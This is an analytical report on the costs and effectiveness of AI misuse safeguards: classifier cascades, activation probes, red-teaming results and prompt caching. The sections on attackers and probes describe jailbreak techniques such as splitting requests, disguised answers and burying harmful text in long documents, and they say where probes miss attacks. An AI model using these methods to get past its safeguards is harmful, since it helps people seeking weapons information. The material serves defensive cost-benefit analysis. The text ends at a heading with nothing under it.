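Experiments cannot measure the chance of a rare catastrophe, so researchers have asked forecasters to estimate it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 specialists and experienced forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results of the laboratory trial, the median fell to 0.2%. When the researchers asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, the median rose to 0.7%.

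A similar survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, also found a median expert estimate of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical levels of ability.

These forecasts cover the whole world and every AI model, so an operator has to estimate its own share of the risk. In the imagined trial, AI adds about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the invented service accounted for a fortieth of that, it would add a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the figure used above. A $1 trillion loss would then mean $100 million a year in expected harm. Light screening would be worth its cost if it prevented more than 1.5% of this harm, and heavy screening if it prevented more than 19.5%.

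But the forecasters disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. If the service's share scales with the lower figure, the expected harm drops to $1.7 million a year. Light screening would then have to prevent 90% of that harm to be worth its cost, and heavy screening would cost more than all the harm it could prevent. With the higher figure, heavy screening would need to prevent only 6% of the expected harm. The fivefold uplift is also hypothetical. The same forecasters expected only 11% of novices with AI to succeed in 2030, though they had not seen the later analysis of the models' mistakes.

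### When attackers can use another model

A blocked attacker may try elsewhere, most likely with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that users can retrain such a model or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Most people lack the skill or motive to do this, but a determined attacker is more likely to have both.

Let b be the share of dangerous attempts a safeguard blocks, s the share of blocked attackers who switch to an unguarded model, and r how useful that model is to them compared with the guarded one. Then

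e = b × (1 − s × r)

Suppose a safeguard blocks 95% of attempts, but 80% of the blocked attackers switch to a substitute that is 90% as useful. The share of expected harm it prevents, e, is then 0.27 rather than 0.95. For the one-in-10,000 risk, the break-even loss rises from $15 billion to about $56 billion for light screening, and from $195 billion to about $730 billion for heavy screening. If every blocked attacker switches and the substitute is just as useful, e is zero and no loss is large enough to justify the safeguard.

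The value of r depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the gap as only several months. The gap can be smaller on particular tasks. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge for biological work.

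Some people with good intentions already switch to another model when a safeguard blocks their work. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that when an experimental OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company's investigators first tried commercial American models, then used a Chinese open-weight model because the American ones refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall he doubts that restrictions on American developers can keep comparable abilities from attackers elsewhere.

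Stoica's argument is strong for old abilities and weaker for new ones. A safeguard on a model that open rivals have already matched prevents little. A safeguard on a model that is ahead of them delays access until they catch up, and those months may be enough to patch software or prepare a vaccine. A safeguard therefore becomes less valuable as a model ages, which is a reason to relax old safeguards on a schedule. If every provider assumed that attackers could go elsewhere, none would install safeguards, and the assumption would become true.

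### Precaution

Because p is so uncertain, some people prefer a decision rule that doesn't depend on it. The best known is the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, so a provider would have to show that its model is safe before removing a safeguard.

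The Rio version of the precautionary principle is compatible with the break-even rule because it calls for cost-effective measures. Its main effect is to stop an operator from treating an unknown probability of harm as zero. The stronger versions forbid every option when there are serious risks on both sides, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005). For example, blocking a biology question might prevent a weapon or delay a treatment. At Hugging Face, safety restrictions hindered people investigating a live attack.

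Providers apply precaution by starting with strict safeguards. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for cyberattacks because the model was more capable, knowing that its classifiers would block some harmless work. It had already loosened its biology classifier in August 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this revision cut blocks by about 85%. Starting strict makes sense when an operator can learn quickly and loosen later, since a few months of excess refusals are easier to undo than a catastrophe, but it is much harder to defend if nobody sets a date for reviewing the evidence.

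### Spending up to gross disproportion

British safety law requires employers to go beyond break-even when guarding against a risk, but not to take every possible precaution. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal ruled that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats this as the same test as reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

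HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses the test as a ratio. A measure is not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a disproportion factor, which is above 1 and rises with the risk. HSE has no formula for the factor, but the rules of thumb it lists for its nuclear inspectors are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

For the invented service at a one-in-10,000 risk, a factor of 10 cuts the break-even loss from $15 billion to $1.5 billion for light screening, and from $195 billion to $19.5 billion for heavy screening. Raising the risk, p, tenfold would have the same effect. A tenfold margin is large for a pipeline with decades of failure records but modest for AI, where the middle half of the forecasts spans a factor of 200.

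The British system also limits how much risk an activity may pose. A 2004 draft of the regulator's principles (held by UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association) rules out activities in the "unacceptable" region, whatever it costs to make them safer. Whether the invented service would be in that region depends on how one counts the risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE set the limit for a member of the public at a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year and regarded one in a million as broadly acceptable. A one-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, spread over eight billion people, gives each person about a one-in-800-million chance of dying, which is far below both figures.

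But the same document also treats an accident at a single site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than one in 5,000 a year. If that limit shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be one in ten million a year for 100,000 deaths, and the invented service's risk would be a thousand times higher. A limit based on deaths in a single event is the better guide here, because individual limits protect people who live near a hazard, and a pandemic could spread far beyond them.

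### Fat tails

All of these calculations use a single figure for L, but a catastrophe could be of almost any size. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the worst outcomes can account for most of the expected loss. He showed that people who learn about a risk from limited data can end up with fat-tailed beliefs about it, meaning that the probability they assign to a loss falls slowly as the loss grows. If they also put no limit on how bad it would be to lose everything, the expected loss is infinite, and the break-even rule would justify almost any expense.

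A simple example reproduces the effect. Suppose the service has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a loss of at least $1 billion, and that, given such a loss, the chance that it exceeds x is ($1 billion ÷ x)^α. A smaller α means a fatter tail. The next table gives the expected loss per year, with any loss above the cap counted as the cap. The lower cap, $100 trillion, is roughly a year of world output.

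| Tail | Losses capped at $100 trillion | Losses capped at $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Thin (α = 2) | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Fat (α = 1) | $1.25 million | $1.5 million |
| Very fat (α = 0.5) | $63 million | $200 million |

Light screening costs $1.5 million. Even if it prevented all of the harm, it would fail the test in the first row, roughly break even in the second and pass easily in the third. Heavy screening, at $19.45 million, would pass only in the third. Raising the cap tenfold triples the expected loss if the tail is very fat, but makes no difference if it is thin. There are no data on AI catastrophes from which to estimate α.

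*The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) replies that Weitzman's infinite expected loss arises only under special conditions, both about the tail and about how people value extreme losses. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2011) argues that there is a limit to how bad any loss can be. With such a limit, the expected loss is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) adds that society faces several possible catastrophes and can't judge the spending on each in isolation, because money spent on one is not available for the others.

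The critics are right that a fat tail doesn't justify unlimited spending, and a provider that accepted the infinite result would have to switch its service off. But Weitzman's warning about averages still holds, because an operator who replaces a wide range of losses with one "typical" figure may leave out most of the expected harm. It is safer to calculate the result under several assumed tails and caps, and to trust a decision more if it holds in most of them.

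### What a firm leaves out

A company deciding for itself would replace L with the part of the loss that it expects to pay. Suppose the provider of the invented service is worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The company can lose at most its own value, and the other 95% of the loss, which economists call an externality, would fall on people outside the firm. A one-in-10,000 risk therefore costs the company at most $5 million a year, while it costs everyone together $100 million. Heavy screening that prevented the harm would be worth $19.45 million to society, but the company would lose money on it because its computing bill alone would be $11.85 million.

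Companies also leave out most of what a refusal costs the user. If a refused request costs the user $2 and the company one cent in lost profit, the company has too little reason to avoid false positives. Suppose a crude keyword filter costs almost nothing to run and refuses 10 million requests a year, 1% of the total. It prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, of which $1 million would have fallen on the company. The company loses $100,000 in profit from the refusals, so it gains by installing the filter, even though its users lose $20 million.

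A self-interested provider may therefore spend too little on safeguards that need a lot of computing and rely too much on cheap ones that refuse many harmless requests. Competition partly corrects the excessive refusals, since users who meet too many can move to a rival. It doesn't protect people whom a stranger harms with the service, because they were never customers. The company takes their losses into account only if the law makes it liable, a regulator requires the safeguard, or its managers choose to count them.

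## Screening all traffic cheaply and checking a small share closely

Almost nobody who uses a chatbot is trying to build a weapon, so a service that examines every request closely spends nearly all of that effort on harmless ones. A cascade uses less computation by running a quick check on all traffic and passing only the suspicious share to a slower, more accurate check. The quick check doesn't have to refuse anyone by itself, so many false alarms are acceptable.

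### What a cascade costs

Let c1 be the cost of the first check, c2 the cost of the second, and q the share of traffic that the first check escalates. Every request goes through the first check and a share q also goes through the second, so the average cost per request is

c1 + q × c2

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade that Anthropic tested, in which the first check is about a third the size of the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If cost is proportional to size, the cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second check on everything. The first check accounts for about 77% of that total, which matches the share the paper reports.

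Because the first check accounts for 77% of the total cost, halving its cost would cut the total by 38%, compared with only 12% from halving the escalated share.

The share q should be measured in computing, not in number of requests. If suspicious conversations are three times as long as average, escalating 10% of all conversations takes as much computing as escalating 30% at average length, and the computing used by the cascade in the example rises from 0.43 to 0.63.

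A cascade also concentrates delay on the requests that get a second check. If 10% of requests get one, the 99th-percentile wait includes it but the median wait does not.

### From 23.7% to about 1%

Anthropic's first design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used two classifiers without a cascade. One checked each request, and the other scored the answer as it appeared. Anthropic trained both on examples generated by a model from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

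The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to sell. An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It blocked 95% of automated attempts to get chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also needed 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, the figures used earlier for heavy screening. Both figures are approximate. Anthropic estimated the computing from the cost per token on a sample of real requests, assuming efficient software. The refusal figure rests on about 19 of 5,000 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.55%.

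Further testing exposed a weakness in judging requests and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or ask for an answer in disguised terms that made sense only when read with the question. These tricks can also make the answers worse. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

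Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Attackers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the classifier needed 50% more computation than the first design.

The two-stage cascade then cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. By the formula, screening accounts for a factor of 2.3. *Constitutional Classifiers++* attributes a factor of three to the updated second-stage classifier. Multiplied together, these give 6.9, which is more than 5.4, so either the real system uses compute that the formula leaves out or one of the figures is rough. Either way, the newer classifier probably saved at least as much as screening did.

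Finally, Anthropic replaced the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. With c1 near zero, the formula gives 0.055 × c2, about one-eighth of 0.43 × c2. The reported reduction is also about eightfold.

| System | Computing (first design = 100) | Approximate addition to the main model's computing | Refusals per million requests | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts |
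|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 730 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 380 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% | 360 | 8.8 |
| Probe-led cascade | 3.5 | 0.8% | 500 | 5.1 |

The third column multiplies the second by 23.7%. The result is only a guide, because the systems guarded different models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model. If Sonnet costs a fifth as much to run as Opus, the same safeguard adds about 5% to the cost of running Sonnet.

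### Slightly more refusals than the system before

The final system's refusal rate was 0.050%, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from 0.38%. The rate is about 32% lower than that of the company's later implementation of the first design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, and 39% higher than the two-stage cascade's 0.036%. Anthropic measured these rates at different times and on different models, so some of the difference may come from the traffic.

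On the invented service, moving from the two-stage cascade to the probe-led one would save about $2.9 million a year in computing but cause another 140,000 wrongful refusals. If each one cost the user $2, users would lose $280,000 a year. The change is worth making unless the average wrongful refusal costs more than about $20, but the provider gets the saving and the refused users bear the loss.

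Scientists may bear a disproportionate share of the overhead. In Anthropic's tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The final system reduces this problem by using a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier), but only for requests that the probe escalates.

The refusal rate is also low partly because the system screens only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Fable 5 launched with broader safeguards that include cyberattacks. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to another model. Up to 5% of sessions may therefore have had at least one fallback, although a session can contain many requests.

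### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Activations carry information about the text, including signs that it is dangerous. A probe reuses them, while a separate classifier has to process the text from the beginning.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

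score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by training on conversations labelled harmful or harmless.

The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, that is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

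A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text. Anthropic therefore trained its probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, and uses a running average in deployment. The training also gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to give high scores to the harmless opening of every conversation that later turned harmful.

### What a probe costs in practice

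As the ADTGuard timings showed, even a small probe can slow a service down. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. They ran Beam on four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, the service produced 4.8% less text per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

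Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's abstract. But this setup used five chips instead of four, so output per chip fell by about 20%. It would be cheaper only if a provider shared the fifth chip among several copies of the model.

Probes also need maintenance. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on the internal representations of one version of a model. Providers often compress or fine-tune their models, and after each change they need to test the probe again and perhaps retrain it. This work costs the same however much traffic the model serves, so the cost per request is highest for small providers and rarely used models.

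Running a probe on a model requires access to its activations, which a hosting firm that buys answers from Anthropic doesn't have. If the firm wants its own check, it has to pay for a stand-alone guard, which adds the delays measured earlier.

### Retraining one layer

A classifier can also share most of the main model and add a small part of its own. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model's final layer to recognise requests about biological weapons. The rest of the computation was the same as for an ordinary answer. This classifier slightly outperformed a separate one that cost about 25% as much to run as the main model. A linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that cost 2% as much to run as the main model.

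The true costs are confidential, but the study uses illustrative figures of 4.25% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the probe. Suppose the second stage costs as much as the main model and the total budget is 5%. By the formula, the provider could escalate 4.9% of traffic with the probe as the first stage, but only 0.75% with the retrained layer. The researchers likewise found that the probe was the best first stage for budgets below 5%, even though the retrained layer was more accurate.

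Some of their cascades were more accurate than the more compute-intensive second classifier alone. The two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage cleared many harmless requests that the second would have flagged. But the test attacks came from people who were trying to break other systems, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a cascade may do worse against someone who targets its first stage.

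### What the attackers found

Anthropic tested its later systems by paying people to try to break them, a practice called red-teaming. They looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. These are more relevant than isolated successes because someone building a weapon needs many answers. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions.

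| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe-led cascade | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-led system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours. That is a good result for a system that uses a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, but one vulnerability is too few to prove that the system is safer. If the system's true vulnerability rate were the same as the two-stage cascade's, 198,000 attempts would still reveal at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. At the first design's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. These estimates treat attempts as independent, which they are not, and Anthropic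 also changed the rewards and half the questions between rounds. The results support the conclusion that the probe did not make the system much weaker, but only suggest that the probe made the system stronger.

Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who is looking. No participant in the reward programme found one for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

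Even a good classifier can fail to block an answer if the software around it is faulty. During the first round of testing, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A cascade has more connections between its parts than a single classifier, so its operator has more to test.

### Choosing what to escalate

Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a cascade with two thresholds. The service allows a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. A language model judges only the cases in between. When the cascade sent about 8% of cases to the language model, it had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone,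 though the margins of error were wide.

The "error rate" in that comparison depends on how the researchers weighted different mistakes. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, because they wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic but considered occasional ones on security questions acceptable. Their chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests and 6.7% of short security questions. A security professional was therefore nearly ten times as likely to set off a false alarm, partly because security questions are harder to judge and partly because the researchers gave those mistakes little weight.

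The escalated share also depends on the customers. At one fixed threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions in one collection and 6.9% of harmless sessions in another, drawn from deployed systems. In the same cascade, traffic like the second collection would need about 12 times as much second-stage checking per session. A provider that estimated q from coding traffic and then sold the service to security firms would have too few chips for its second stage.

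### Cascades with several stages

A cascade can still use a lot of computing. OpenAI monitors its own models during training and testing with a system that runs probes on every token and escalates concerns to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes the layers after the probes: a model reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows before a human responds.

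The total cost can reach 20% when the cost of each stage is added up. Suppose the probes are free, a reviewer costs as much as the work it reviews and sees 10% of it, and an investigator costs ten times as much as the work it reviews and sees 1%. Each of the two later stages then adds 10%. These shares are invented, but they show why the cost of the probe is a poor guide to the cost of the whole system. OpenAI's monitors also do a harder task than a filter for weapons questions. They check long sequences of actions for theft, sabotage and attempts to defeat safeguards, and a single action may look harmless on its own.

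### Can a safety tax fall on only a few requests?

Expensive safeguards add less overhead when a provider applies them to only a small share of requests. By the same formula, if a provider spends 100 times the normal cost on 0.1% of requests, its overhead is 0.001 × 100, or 10%. It could use the money for several independent checks, a slower and more thoroughly tested model, or an expert's time. People often object that a provider who pays for expensive safeguards will lose customers to one who doesn't, but this objection usually assumes that the safety tax falls equally on every request.

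The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on finding the right 0.1% of requests. If the sorting is ten times less precise and 1% of requests get the treatment, the overhead is 100%. At the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalates, the overhead is 550%. A probe alone is therefore much too imprecise to decide which requests get a treatment with this much overhead.

Two stages of sorting can reach the required precision. Anthropic's full system flags only 0.05% of requests, so spending 100 times the normal cost on each flagged request would raise the total cost by 5%. The invented service would spend $5 on each of 500,000 flagged requests, or $2.5 million a year. It already refuses these requests, so the extra check would mainly let harmless ones through. The check would not be worth the cost if a wrong refusal costs the user $2 on average, but it would be at $15.

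Later stages cannot catch what the first stage lets through, however good they are. If the first stage escalates 90% of dangerous requests and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 90%. If an attacker learns to get half of their requests past the first stage, the cascade catches at most 50% of that attacker's requests, even if the second stage uses 100 times as much compute as an ordinary answer.

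Google's tests suggest this worry is realistic. The chosen probe, used alone, missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks and 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to hide their purpose. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks inside very long documents, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The chosen probe, which takes the highest score from any short stretch of text, missed 3% of the attacks in very long documents. An operator can also catch more attacks by lowering the threshold for escalation, as Anthropic did when it set its two-stage cascade to escalate the vast majority of known attacks. However, this raises q, and with it the cost.

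Random checks offer some protection against a blind spot in the first stage. Anthropic's second stage must cost about 18% as much as the main model to give a total overhead of 1% with 5.5% of traffic escalated. Sending it a random 1% of the traffic that the probe clears would add about 0.18 percentage points to the overhead, or $90,000 a year on the invented service. Each dangerous request that the probe missed would have only a 1% chance of being checked. But if someone used the same trick 200 times, the chance that at least one request would be checked is 87%, and a person who needs help throughout a long project may well ask that often.

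The argument for concentrating safety overhead on a small share of actions is strongest where the operator can recognise a critical action without judging anyone's intentions. For example, an operator can let an agent read and draft freely but closely check every payment or deletion. The agent can't avoid the check by making a payment look innocent, because the check applies to all payments. This works less well for a chatbot that answers questions about biology, where the dangerous output is text and can be spread over many ordinary-looking answers.

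## Using prompt caching to lower the cost of safeguards

Prompt caching saves computation by reusing earlier work on text that stays the same, whereas a cascade saves it by checking less traffic closely. Safeguards contain a lot of unchanging text. The safety rules at the front of a system prompt are identical in every request, as are the instructions that precede each conversation in a classifier's prompt.

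### What the provider stores

A model computes lists of numbers called keys and values for every token it reads. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter and draws information from their values, a step called attention. According to OpenAI's caching guide, the cache holds these keys and values, not the text itself. When a new request begins with the same text, the model loads them and starts processing where the shared text ends.

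The opening has to match exactly because a token's keys and values depend on every token before it. As Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, point out, two requests can therefore share stored work only from the first token up to the first difference. Serving software finds the match by cutting the prompt into blocks and giving each one a fingerprint. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) sets out the rule:

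h_j = H(h_{j−1}, tokens in block j)

Here H turns any input into a short code, and each block's code depends on the one before it. Changing a word in the prompt therefore changes the code for its block and every later block, but the earlier blocks remain usable.

### What writing and reading cost

Providers charge one price to write text to the cache and a much lower price to read it. The table lists both as multiples of the normal input price, using figures from Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and the OpenAI and Google Cloud guides.

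| Provider and model | Write | Read | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 or 2 | 0.025 | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 1.25 or 2 | 0.05 | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 1.25 or 2.5 | 0.1 | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | 1.25 or 2.5 | 0.05 | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours |
| Google, automatic caching | 1 | 0.1 | Up to 24 hours, usually less |
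| Google, caches that customers create | 1, plus storage | 0.1 | 1 hour unless the customer changes it |

Writing to the cache costs more for the longer lifetime. Each read restarts the 5-minute and 30-minute lifetimes at no charge, but not the 12-hour one. Google's price list gives storage fees of $0.50 to $4.50 per million tokens per hour at standard rates. On its third-generation Pro model, each read saves $1.80 per million tokens and storage costs $4.50 per million tokens per hour, so a stored text must be read at least 2.5 times an hour to cover its storage cost.

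To be cached, a text must have at least 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's newer models and between 512 and 4,096 on Anthropic's, depending on the model. The web-hosting firm's 500 tokens of safety rules would be 12 tokens short of the minimum on Fable 5.2, and Anthropic would charge the full price without reporting an error. But the rest of the fixed system prompt counts towards the minimum too. If the firm caches it with the rules, each read of the rules costs 0.01 cents instead of 0.4.

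### A 2,000-token safety instruction

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $1 per million cached ones. A 2,000-token safety instruction therefore costs $0.02 per request without caching and $0.002 when the model reads it from the cache. At a million requests a day, reading the instruction from the cache lowers its daily cost from $20,000 to $2,000.

Writing the instruction to the cache costs $0.025 each time, which hardly matters at a million requests a day. OpenAI keeps cached text on individual machines, and traffic above 15 requests a minute can spill over to other machines, which need their own copies. A million requests a day is about 700 a minute, which might need 47 copies. Even if the operator paid to write every copy to the cache again each half hour, the writes would cost less than $60 a day.

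With few repeats, the write price matters much more. If N requests share one write, their average cost, as a multiple of the normal price, is

(w + (N − 1) × r) / N

where w is the write multiple and r the read multiple.

| Requests per write | Cost per request, 30-minute cache | Cost per request, 12-hour cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0250 | $0.0500 |
| 2 | $0.0135 | $0.0260 |
| 10 | $0.0043 | $0.0068 |
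| 100 | $0.0022 | $0.0025 |
| 1,000 | $0.0020 | $0.0020 |

The 30-minute cache becomes cheaper than the uncached $0.02 from the second request and the 12-hour cache from the third, provided those requests arrive before the entry expires. If requests come at random, at an average of λ an hour, and an entry lasts T hours after its last use, the share that arrive before it expires is 1 − e^(−λT). By this formula, the 30-minute cache on GPT-6 Astra saves money only for customers who send more than about 12 requests a day, and the five-minute cache on Fable 5.2 only for those who send more than about 66. Real requests cluster in working hours, so the true thresholds are probably lower.

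The minimum length for caching can make a longer safety text cheaper than a short one. Suppose an operator's whole fixed prompt is 500 tokens, too short to cache on GPT-6 Astra. Expanding it to 1,024 tokens with worked examples costs less in total from the third request on, and with heavy use the cost per request falls to about that of 102 uncached tokens. OpenAI advises checking that the model still behaves as intended after such a change.

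### Where to put the safety text

Fixed safety text should go at the front of the prompt, and anything that varies should go at the end. Developers often get this wrong without noticing. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agent projects, and 108 of them had produced no error. PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about private documents, put the exact time at the start of its system prompt, so no two prompts matched until a developer replaced the time with the date. In another project, software that reassembled the system prompt on every turn raised costs by about 75%. An operator with a timestamp in front of the 2,000-token instruction would pay $20,000 a day or more instead of $2,000, even though the answers would look normal.

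The operator also has to place a marker, called a breakpoint, where the stored stretch should end. The automatic settings at Anthropic and OpenAI place it at the end of the latest message. This suits a growing conversation, but in a service that answers unrelated single questions, the stored stretch includes a question that nobody will repeat. Such a service pays the write price on every request, which comes to $25,000 a day for the example's safety text, until an engineer adds a breakpoint directly after the fixed part.

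Frequent rule changes add little to a busy service's costs. Changing the rules every hour would require 24 cache writes a day for each of the 47 copies, which would cost about $28 a day in total. But a service with only ten requests an hour would pay $0.0043 per request instead of about $0.002.

Rules that differ by user are much more expensive. If the million daily requests came from 100,000 users, each with a personal 2,000-token safety text and ten requests a day at random times, about 81% of requests would miss a 30-minute cache. The safety text would then cost $20,700 a day, slightly more than with no caching. If the first 1,800 tokens were the same for everyone and only the last 200 differed, it would cost about $3,800 a day. Special permissions, such as one for a verified virologist, should therefore go after the shared rules.

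*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of actual savings, taken from research agents with 10,000-token system prompts on four models. With the best setting for each model, caching cut costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%. Caching everything made GPT-4o 8.8% slower, probably because it spent time storing search results that no later request reused. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* advertises up to 80% less waiting, but the wait fell by 13% and 31% for the two OpenAI models in the study. These models are now old, and OpenAI did not yet charge extra for cache writes, so the cost figures are a weak guide for services that rarely reuse cached text.

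### A classifier that rereads the conversation

A classifier that judges whole conversations rereads the earlier messages on every turn. If each of 20 turns adds 500 tokens, the classifier reads 105,000 tokens, although the finished conversation has 10,000. With its own cache, it processes each message once and loads earlier ones from the cache. If cache writes cost 1.25 times the normal input price and cache reads cost 0.1 times, the total cost falls to that of 22,000 uncached tokens, a saving of 79%.

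One model cannot use another's keys and values, so the classifier needs its own cache, and a fallback to a different model starts without the stored text. The classifier's prompt should begin with its fixed instructions, followed by the conversation in its original order. Shortening or summarising old messages saves tokens but breaks the cache match from the first changed message onward. A cache entry can also expire if the user pauses for too long. Anthropic counts the five-minute cache lifetime from the start of a request, so if an answer takes four minutes to write, the user has about one minute to reply before the entry can expire.

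OpenAI gives two examples that resemble safety checks. A model that grades finished conversations using fixed instructions and examples read about 70% of its input tokens from the cache. If cached tokens are billed at 0.1 times the normal input price, this cuts the input bill by roughly 63%, not counting the cost of writing to the cache. An agent with long conversations read more than 90% of its input tokens from the cache.

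### What caching does not save

Caching has no effect on output tokens, so it does little for guards that write long explanations, such as GuardReasoner.

Even when the model loads a safety instruction from the cache, it still has to attend to all of the instruction's keys and values for every new token, so a long instruction slows the answer slightly. The keys and values also take up memory on the chip. Training the rules into the model's weights would avoid both problems, but changing the rules would then mean training the model again.

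The caching discount doesn't cancel the surcharge for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the surcharge on that model doubles the cache rates too. Cache reads don't count against a customer's usage limit at Anthropic, but they do at OpenAI. Caching also has no effect on false positives.

### Why customers do not share a cache

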